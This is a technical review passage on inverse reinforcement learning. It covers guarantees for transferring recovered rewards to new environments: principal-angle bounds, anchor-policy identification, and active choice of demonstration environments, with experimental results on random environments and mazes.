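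The constants are very large. With three states, two actions, γ = 0.9, rewards between −1 and 1, a uniformly random start and the usual entropy bonus with weight 1, the published formula multiplies ε̂ by about 10¹⁹, even at an angle of 90 degrees. Replacing the entropy with Tsallis entropy, a related measure of randomness, lowers the factor to about 10¹³. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and describe the worst case. In their experiment with experts on a grid under north and east winds, stronger wind increased the angle and improved transfer to two new environments, as the theorem predicts.

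They expect similar guarantees to be difficult to obtain for experts without a preference for randomness, because step 1 fails. In the three-state example, a Bellman-optimal expert loses nothing in the move from (0, 1, 0) to (0, 0, −1).

### Transfer from a single expert

With one expert, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour can guarantee transfer only to nearby environments. Their bound has a term that grows with the largest principal angle between the old and new environments, and more demonstrations don't reduce it. They also bound the sine of that angle by the difference between the transition probabilities. In the three-state example, where only one row changes, this second bound is 2.7. Since a sine can't exceed 1, the bound doesn't limit the angle even for this modest change.

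Hao and colleagues remove the ambiguity by assuming a value for the average reward in each state under a chosen "anchor" policy. This selects one reward from all those that differ by shaping. The recovered reward depends heavily on the anchor. If the true reward is (0, 1, 0) and the analyst sets the reward for a1 to zero in every state, the recovered reward for a2 is −0.03, −0.21 and −0.03. The planner then prefers a1 in every environment, as it does with the copying reward. The analyst could not tell from the expert's behaviour that the anchor was wrong.

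Given a valid anchor, Hao and colleagues reduce estimation error by solving the equations for both environments together. Small errors in the first environment's value function then cancel to first order, although sampling errors in both sets of data remain. The more obvious method estimates the reward from the first environment and then plans with it in the second, so any error in the first stage passes directly into the second. The joint method requires demonstrations that cover the states and actions that the best policy for the new environment would visit. They report that tests on a simulator of sepsis treatment support the theory.

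### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

If demonstrations are hard to collect but the environment is easy to change, the learner can ask the expert to act where its behaviour would reveal most about the reward. According to Rolland and colleagues, Amin and Singh (2016) showed that such queries can recover the reward up to a constant. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) give what they believe are the first guarantees on how many demonstrations a learner needs when it selects environments to make the reward transfer.

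The learner has a finite set of environments with known transition probabilities. In each of n rounds, it picks one and observes m trajectories of H steps from a soft expert whose weight on randomness, λ, is known. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the learner has to find the feature weights. It aims to minimize the largest transfer loss over the set of environments.

For each environment, Villin and colleagues compute an information matrix, the second derivative of the best achievable value with respect to the weights. It shows how strongly the expert's policy would respond to a change of the weights in each direction. Shaping, for example, produces no response. Adding the matrices of the environments visited so far gives the accumulated information M_k after k rounds. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error e in the estimated weights then satisfies

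e · M_k e ≤ b_k², where b_k² = 16d*/((1 − 1/e₀)² m) × log(3d*km/(λδ)).

Here e₀ is the base of the natural logarithm, and d* is an effective dimension that compares the noise in the demonstrations with the information in them. The possible weights form an ellipsoid that is narrower in directions where the expert's behaviour gives more information.

An environment's information gain is the largest ratio, over all directions, of the information it would add to the information already accumulated. The transfer loss there is at most this gain times b_k². The algorithm first cycles through all the environments to obtain a rough estimate, and then always picks the one with the largest estimated gain. Each choice adds information where it was scarcest, so the largest remaining gain falls roughly as 1/k. After n rounds, the loss in every available environment is at most of order

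d* d_U/(nm),

up to logarithmic factors, where d_U is the number of independent directions that the set of environments can reveal. The bound requires that the first phase use at most half the rounds and that m not exceed d*H²/λ. The loss falls as 1/n, whereas Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2024 analysis gives 1/√n, because the error in the weights shrinks as 1/√n and the loss depends on its square.

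In an environment outside the available set, the loss has a second term, a bias that depends on how much the best policy there changes when the reward changes in directions that cannot be identified from any available environment. More demonstrations do not reduce this bias, but a more varied set of environments can.

The guarantee holds only if the first phase is long. With one trajectory per round, the formulas imply more than 80 rounds for each of the d_U directions, before including a logarithmic factor. The reported comparisons used one trajectory per round for 100 rounds, so the theorem does not cover them. Villin and colleagues set the first phase to a third of the rounds and also tested a version without that phase.

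One experiment used sets of ten random environments, each with 20 states and five actions. When all ten gave the same information about the reward, choosing among them made no difference. The table gives the largest loss over 1,000 new environments after training on more varied sets, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs.

| Method | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no first phase | 2.86 | 12.63 |
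| Active choice, both phases | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| An earlier method for choosing environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment only | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning | 15.05 | 20.01 |

In the evenly varied set, most of the benefit comes from using several environments rather than one. Choosing environments actively matters more when a few are unlike the rest, because a learner that takes each in turn keeps returning to redundant ones.

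The other experiment used sets of 100 random mazes with three possible goals. Without a first phase, a learner that actively chose its mazes needed 20 trajectories to reach the same loss as one that took each maze in turn and used 100. The claim that the method needs up to five times fewer demonstrations comes from this result, which applies to the version without a guarantee. The version with both phases caught up after about 60 trajectories. The learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. In these mazes a soft expert wanders at random, which shows that the states it can reach are all equally rewarding.
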